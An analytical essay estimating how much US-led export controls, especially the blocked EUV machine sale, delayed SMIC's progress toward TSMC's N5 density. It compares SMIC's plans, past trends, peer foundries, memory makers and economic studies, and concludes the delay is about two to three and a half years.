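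The density of TSMC's N5 process is a convenient point for comparing the estimates. TSMC and SMIC both reached 7 nm without EUV, but TSMC used EUV for N5, and SMIC had planned to use it for its own 5 nm process. In October 2026, SMIC's lag at N5's density was already at least 6.4 years. The lag will be 7.7 years if SMIC's next process takes as long as its last one and reaches phones in February 2028.

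The estimate also depends on which controls the analyst removes from the scenario. If only the block on EUV machines is removed, SMIC gets them and keeps Huawei's orders, but if all the controls are removed, Huawei probably stays with TSMC. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until late 2020, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Here, "without the controls" means without any of the measures since 2019.

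### SMIC's plans for EUV

SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in April 2018. The price was $120 million (DutchNews, *Chip machinery maker ASML wins first order from China*, 2018), and delivery was expected by early 2019 (CDRinfo, *Chinese Chipmaker SMIC Orders $120m EUV System*, 2018). By November 2019, the schedule had moved to delivery at the end of that year and installation by mid-2020 (*ASML delays EUV machine shipment to SMIC*, 2019).

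The Dutch government had granted an export licence in 2018. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes how American officials then tried to stop the shipment. The machine's American content was below the 25% threshold for requiring an American licence, so the officials lobbied the Dutch. On 18 July 2019, the White House gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on the possible consequences of the sale. The Dutch licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the government didn't renew it.

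ASML denied press reports that it had delayed the order under American pressure. It told the South China Morning Post, in *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports delayed China order is due to US pressure*, that it couldn't ship while its request for a new licence was pending. That is compatible with Reuters' account that Washington pressed the Dutch government. Fortune (2024) later attributed the block to "U.S. rules imposed in 2019", which seems to be wrong. An analyst who counted only formal American rules would miss the restriction that probably slowed SMIC most.

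In a resignation letter in December 2020, SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, wrote that N+1 was in mass production and that SMIC had finished developing 7 nm, with risk production due in April 2021. He wrote that work on the eight hardest technologies for 5 nm and 3 nm was under way, but that full development could begin only when the EUV machine arrived. Fortune's *Shares of China’s chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020) reported that the letter circulated in online media while SMIC was still trying to reach him. Zafar's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* includes a full translation.

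Zafar's article says that SMIC had completed those eight technologies, but the translated letter says only that the work was proceeding "in an orderly manner", which puts SMIC further from a 5 nm process. Liang also had reason to present his record favourably, because he was protesting against the board's choice of his former TSMC superior, Chiang Shang-yi, as vice chairman. He later withdrew his resignation and stayed on as co-chief executive, according to Verdict.

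If SMIC had installed the machine in mid-2020 and started full development of 5 nm then, a rough estimate based on other buyers' experience is that it would have reached 5 nm between mid-2023 and early 2026. By May 2018, TSMC had ordered eight EUV machines and Intel three. TSMC began making N5 two years after that date, and Intel sold its first processors made with EUV in December 2023, about 5.6 years after it. TSMC already knew EUV well, so three years would have been fast for SMIC. Intel's 5.6 years can serve as the slow case.

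SMIC's plans also tended to slip. TechPowerUp's *SMIC 7nm-class N+1 Foundry Node Going Live by Q4-2020* reported a target of small-scale production by the end of 2020. Liang's letter suggests that SMIC met that target, but its first known customer, the mining company MinerVa, dated mass production of its chip to July 2021. The 7 nm process that Liang listed separately from N+1 was probably N+2. TSMC took about a year to go from risk to volume production on N7. At that pace, N+2 would have reached volume production in April 2022. It appeared in a phone in August 2023, 16 months later.

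Adding a year for slippage moves the fast schedule to mid-2024. The slow schedule doesn't need an extra year, because Intel's 5.6 years already include plenty of delay. On these schedules, SMIC's lag at N5's density would have been between 4.1 and 5.7 years without the controls, so the controls would account for 2.0 to 3.6 of the projected 7.7 years. This may understate their effect, because SMIC went on the Entity List in December 2020, which may have caused part of N+2's delay.

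There are also reasons to trust the plan less. A single EUV machine is enough for development but not for volume production, so SMIC would have needed many more machines, and a Dutch licence for each. Not all of SMIC's backers were committed to pursuing the most advanced nodes. Caixin's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020) reports that some major stakeholders had wanted the company to explore chiplets, which combine several smaller chips in one package, but that Liang had little interest.

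The same article gives reason to be cautious about forecasts of what controls will do. SMIC told investors that being added to the Entity List would make work at 10 nm and below difficult, and industry analysts thought it "all but certain" that the company's future lay in older technologies. MinerVa's 7 nm-class chip went into mass production seven months later.

### The trend before the controls

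SMIC trailed TSMC by 3.8 years at 28 nm in 2015 and by 4.3 years at 14 nm in 2019. Neither process uses EUV, and SMIC reached both before the US added it to the Entity List. Extrapolating from that record gives another estimate of the lag without the controls, but the estimate depends on which part of the record is used.

| Assumption about SMIC's lag | Lag at N5's density without controls (years) | Delay already by October 2026 (years) | Delay if SMIC matches N5 in February 2028 (years) |
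|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at its level for N+1 in 2021 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Stays at its level for 14 nm in 2019 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Keeps growing as it did from 2015 to 2019 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Keeps growing as it did from 2008 to 2019 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

From 2015 to 2019 the lag grew by about 0.12 years per year. From 2008 it grew by about 0.25 years per year, if the starting point is the middle of GAO's estimate of one to two years. GAO compared China with American firms, so the last row also reflects a change in the leader China is measured against.

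The first row is probably too optimistic, because it relies on the date of a mining chip. The last row is probably too pessimistic. eeNews Europe described SMIC in 2019 as stalled at about 28 nm for years, but that had begun to change when Liang arrived in 2017. According to Zafar, Liang brought 200 engineers from Samsung. SMIC then went from 28 nm to a 7 nm-class process in under four years. Liang wrote in his letter that this would take an average company more than ten years.

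A trend that starts in 2008 mostly describes SMIC before that team arrived. The two middle rows, with a delay of about three years, seem the most reasonable, but they rest on only two measurements of the lag, at 28 nm and 14 nm.

eeNews Europe also wrote that SMIC needed EUV to make 7 nm chips. TSMC had been making them without it for more than a year. Anyone who used that claim to predict the effect of the Dutch decision would have expected SMIC to stop one node earlier than it did.

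### Foundries that could buy EUV machines

Several other chipmakers could buy EUV machines throughout this period, and their records differ widely. DutchNews lists their orders in May 2018.

| Company | EUV machines ordered by May 2018 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 8 | N5 in 2020, N3 in 2022, N2 in 2025 |
| Samsung | 6 | new node names within about a year of TSMC's |
| Intel | 3 | first EUV processors in December 2023, 18A in late 2025 |
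| GlobalFoundries | 1 | gave up its 7 nm process in August 2018 |
| UMC | none reported | stayed at 14 nm and above |

GlobalFoundries had the money and permission to buy an EUV machine, but it stopped developing leading-edge nodes because it didn't expect enough business to justify the cost. UMC, a larger foundry than SMIC when the controls began, made a similar choice. If SMIC would have done the same without the controls, then the controls didn't delay it. But SMIC was less likely to stop, because its state shareholders wanted advanced chips for reasons other than profit.

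Intel's progress gives a rough limit on how well SMIC might have done without the controls. Intel had far more money and experience than SMIC and had led the industry until a few years earlier, but its 18A process is less dense than TSMC's N3 generation, which entered production in December 2022. Intel was therefore about three years behind in density when 18A arrived, and it seems unlikely that SMIC would have done better. If SMIC would have reached N5's density at least three years late without the controls, then the controls account for at most 4.7 of the projected 7.7 years.

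An analyst could try to cancel out such differences by comparing how much each company's lag changed, but the result depends on the comparison company. Intel's lag in density rose from a year or less in 2019 to about three years in late 2025, an increase of at least two years. SMIC's rose from 4.3 years to between 5.5 and 6.5, an increase of 1.2 to 2.2 years. Subtracting Intel's increase from SMIC's gives an effect that is close to zero or even negative, and a negative effect would mean the controls had helped SMIC. Samsung's lag by node name hardly changed, so using Samsung instead would attribute almost all of SMIC's increase to the controls. One comparison company is therefore too few, and only about four are available.

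Chipmakers that can buy equipment freely are also still advancing the frontier. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reports that Samsung and TSMC will join Intel in adopting high-NA EUV machines, which print finer patterns and cost up to $400 million each. Even without the controls, SMIC would have had to buy several of these machines to keep its lag from growing.

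### CXMT and YMTC

China's memory makers have depended less on EUV than SMIC has, so their progress might show how far a Chinese chipmaker trails for reasons other than export controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, the DRAM maker CXMT was still not on the Entity List in September 2025 and could buy American tools.

Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory in a Huawei phone and judged its process, G4, to be roughly equivalent to the generation other manufacturers call 1z. The Samsung memory in other phones came from the next generation, 1a, which Samsung has shipped in volume since 2022. The American company Micron announced mass production of 1z memory in August 2019, and the CXMT package dates from November 2025. CXMT's lag at 1z was therefore at most about six years, and less if it started making G4 chips well before then.

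A lack of EUV machines can't explain that lag, because Micron made 1z and the next two generations without them. A Chinese chipmaker can evidently trail by five years or so even where DUV is enough. But CXMT was founded only in 2016, whereas SMIC had been making chips since the early 2000s, so some of CXMT's lag comes from its late start.

CXMT has also faced export controls. The Congressional Research Service says the company reportedly recalculated its chips' dimensions to stay outside the October 2022 limit for DRAM. New DRAM controls followed in December 2024.

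By contrast, YMTC, which makes NAND storage chips, went from its founding to near the frontier in about six years while it had full access to foreign tools. NAND makers add capacity mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells, which requires good etching and deposition tools more than fine lithography. By late 2022, YMTC was selling chips with 232 layers, only months after Micron introduced its own. The US government put YMTC on the Entity List that December.

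Judging by the two companies, the lag without EUV problems could therefore be anywhere from a few months to about six years. That range is too wide to narrow the estimate for SMIC, and neither kind of memory is similar enough to logic for us to tell which end applies.

### Statistical studies

Economists can study many more firms if they measure something other than process nodes. Most use a method called difference-in-differences:

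effect = (controlled group after − before) − (uncontrolled group after − before)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a global chip shortage. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the controls.

The strongest evidence that controls can stimulate research concerns an earlier rule, the 2007 US restrictions on exports to China of goods with possible military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares products the rule covered with products it narrowly excluded. Affected Chinese firms sharply cut imports of the controlled goods, raised R&D spending by 49.1% and filed 41.3% more patents. Patents in related technologies rose by 65.1%, but patents on other subjects also rose, by 41.6%.

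This design is more convincing than most because the two sets of products are closely matched, but the effect may not apply to lithography. A firm that loses access to an ordinary component can often develop a substitute within a few years, while ASML needed nearly two decades to turn its first EUV demonstration into a commercial machine.

Two studies found different effects of the Entity List on Chinese firms' R&D. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, studied companies on China's domestic stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that those placed on the Entity List increased both R&D and patent applications. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, paired sanctioned firms with similar unsanctioned ones, using data from 2015 to 2022, and found no increase in R&D spending or in its share of the firm's resources.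 Both studies cover 2017 to 2022, so the choice of firms and comparison groups probably explains much of the difference.

Listing appears to shrink the average firm. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) estimate that it cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, but had no significant effect on solvency. The three economists work at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. They compared firms after listing with similar firms that were not listed at the time, using data from 2012 to 2024.

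The average effect is a poor guide to SMIC. Of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list, 660 matched a commercial database, and the sample is the 149 of those with enough data to use. Average revenue before listing was about 700 million yuan, while SMIC's was around 40 times that in 2020. The data also don't show whether a firm moved business to a new, unlisted company, which would look like a collapse in revenue. SMIC grew after its listing, and Global Times reports that its net profit rose by 123.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

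Trade data relate more closely to the tools that SMIC needs. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, studies monthly exports from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024. Its triple-difference design compares targeted with untargeted products, China with other destinations, and the months before a rule with those after it. The paper covers country-wide rules but not the Entity List.

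American chip exports to China fell by 21%, but the study found no significant change in American exports of chipmaking equipment. Equipment exports from other economies rose by 66.2%, roughly $11 billion above the earlier annual average. They rose by 139% from the European Union and 65% from Japan, and the increase became visible about eight months after a rule took effect.

If these estimates are right, more foreign tools reached China after the country-wide rules up to 2024. But the design can't separate a response to the American rules from a rush to buy before the Dutch and Japanese rules arrived, and Chinese subsidies may have raised demand for the targeted products. The trade categories also put advanced and older machines under the same codes, so they can't show how many of the extra tools could make 7 nm chips.

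Knowledge may have become harder to obtain at the same time. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields relative to other fields, while applications from other countries did not decline significantly. But patents are public wherever a company files them, so fewer filings in China don't necessarily mean that Chinese engineers learn less.

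None of these studies measures node progress, and their results can't be used to estimate it. Global Times puts SMIC's R&D spending at $258.4 million for the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 billion a year. If the controls had raised that spending by 49%, the increase Liu and colleagues found in 2007, the extra amount would be about $340 million a year, or roughly 5% of TSMC's R&D spending in 2024. The data don't indicate how many months of progress that extra spending would produce at a company without EUV machines.

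### Did the controls slow China or speed it up?

People who think the controls slowed China usually start with EUV. Feith told senators that American cooperation with the Netherlands since 2019 had helped keep China from the frontier of chipmaking at scale. Liang's letter is better evidence for this than Feith's testimony, because Liang was in charge of SMIC's advanced processes and wrote that 5 nm had not entered full development because SMIC lacked an EUV machine. Smuggling and complaints from Chinese companies, which Feith cites as signs that the policy is "biting", suggest that AI chips are scarce in China, but they are only indirect evidence about SMIC's process.

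Some critics also accept that the controls caused delay. In *“As Large of a Lead as Possible”?*, a case study from a Berlin think tank, Klumpp and Hensing (2024) quote Paul Triolo, whom they call "hardly a cheerleader" of the controls. He wrote in November 2024 that Chinese firms faced severe limits on technology, support and spare parts and were unlikely to catch up.

The main reply is that engineers find other routes. Ansgar Baums, as summarised by Klumpp and Hensing, calls it a "chokepoint fallacy" to think that withholding a few critical inputs will stop a technology. SMIC's N+3, made with DUV alone, partly supports him, but it arrived five years after TSMC's N6, so finding another route can still mean years of delay.

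A different objection is that the controls have backfired by pushing China to build its own industry. Global Times argues this, citing SMIC's rising profit and research budget. Higher profit is weak evidence, because a company can earn more from the same process when demand for AI chips is high and its customers have few other suppliers. The domestic share of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases more than tripled in three years, which is much better evidence.

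Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and that its push for self-reliance is older than the chip rules. The dates support the second point. The Congressional Research Service traces the national chip policy to 2014, when China set out to build a world-leading industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. Fortune (2021) reports that planners already wanted domestic production to supply 70% of the chips China uses by 2025, up from 16%.

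Still, a government target doesn't make a fab buy an untested machine. SMIC ordered from ASML when it could, and a Chinese toolmaker had little chance of winning such orders while better foreign machines were available. The controls gave fabs a reason to try domestic tools and help improve them, and so quite plausibly sped up China's tool industry.

Faster progress by Chinese toolmakers wouldn't mean that the controls sped up SMIC. Without the controls, SMIC could have used ASML's machines in addition to any Chinese ones. SMIC's process could benefit on balance only if Chinese toolmakers surpassed ASML, or at least offered something SMIC couldn't otherwise have bought. Forecasts for Chinese EUV machines in volume run from the early 2030s to the 2040s, so any such benefit is a long way off.

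A better argument that the controls helped SMIC's process is that they moved Huawei's orders from TSMC to SMIC. If Huawei had stayed with TSMC, SMIC might have developed a 5 nm process with hardly anyone to buy it, and perhaps abandoned the effort as GlobalFoundries did. But SMIC had ordered its EUV machine and was well advanced with N+1 before Huawei lost access to TSMC, so it evidently meant to go on without Huawei's orders. Not having them would more likely have slowed SMIC than stopped it.

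### Why the effects are hard to separate

Gregory Allen, whom Klumpp and Hensing cite, warns against judging controls with simple counterfactuals, because a control's effect depends on the market, the technology, the target's ability and enforcement. In SMIC's case, several of these changed at once.

Stockpiling makes it harder to date when a control should start to have an effect. Mobile World Live reported that SMIC bought $1.2 billion of equipment from ASML, none of it EUV, between March 2020 and March 2021. That period includes SMIC's first months on the Entity List, which it joined in December 2020. A study that treated that month as the point when SMIC lost access to new tools would wrongly find that it progressed well without them, because it was still receiving them.

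Because of leaks, the controls SMIC faced were weaker than the written rules. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the Entity List works by address, so a company can move restricted technology from a listed fab to an unlisted one in the same facility. The Justice Department has been investigating possible sales to SMIC by Applied Materials through a South Korean subsidiary, according to the Congressional Research Service. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, projects that China's several hundred DUV machines will be capable of printing millions of advanced dies in 2026. It recommends limits based on what a tool can do, a presumption of denial for all of China and an end to servicing. Any estimate based on SMIC's record therefore measures the effect of leaky controls, and tighter ones might have had a larger effect.

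The rules also overlapped, so no statistical method can divide a single company's delay among them. In about eighteen months from mid-2019, SMIC lost its EUV machine, Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier, and SMIC went on the Entity List. What each rule restricted gives a little evidence of its effect. The block on EUV directly affected the 5 nm process SMIC was planning, while SMIC continued to buy DUV machines for years. Most of the delay at N5's density therefore probably comes from the EUV decision, and the later rules on tools have probably mattered more for output.

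Chinese subsidies further complicate the estimate, because Beijing might have spent some of the money anyway and added the rest in response to the controls. Only the added spending counts as part of the controls' effect, and it would make that effect smaller. No published budget separates the two amounts.

All of this matters more because China has had essentially one foundry at the frontier, with one unusually capable development team. If Liang had left for good in December 2020, SMIC might have progressed more slowly, and an analyst looking only at dates would have attributed the difference to the controls.

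### A range for the delay

The methods can be set side by side for N5's density, where SMIC's projected lag is 7.7 years.

| Method | Lag without controls (years) | Delay from the controls (years) |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's plans, allowing for slippage | 4.1 to 5.7 | 2.0 to 3.6 |
| Trend since 2015, steady or growing | 4.3 to 4.9 | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| Intel's record as the best case | at least 3 | at most 4.7 |
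| SMIC gives up, like GlobalFoundries | never reaches N5's density | none |

A reasonable estimate is that the controls delay SMIC by two to three and a half years. This assumes that SMIC would have installed its first EUV machine in 2020 and received licences for more, that its owners would have kept paying for advanced processes without most of Huawei's business, and that its next process will match the density of TSMC's N5 in February 2028. On those assumptions, the controls account for between a quarter and just under half of SMIC's lag behind TSMC at that density, and SMIC would have been at least four years behind without them.

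Much of the delay is still a forecast. Assuming the same lags without controls, only about 0.7 to 2.3 years of it had accumulated by October 2026, and it will grow by a year for each further year SMIC takes to match N5. The controls have probably set SMIC back by one node. If SMIC had introduced a 5 nm process by late 2025, as all but the slowest of these schedules imply, it would have trailed TSMC's N2 by two nodes instead of three.
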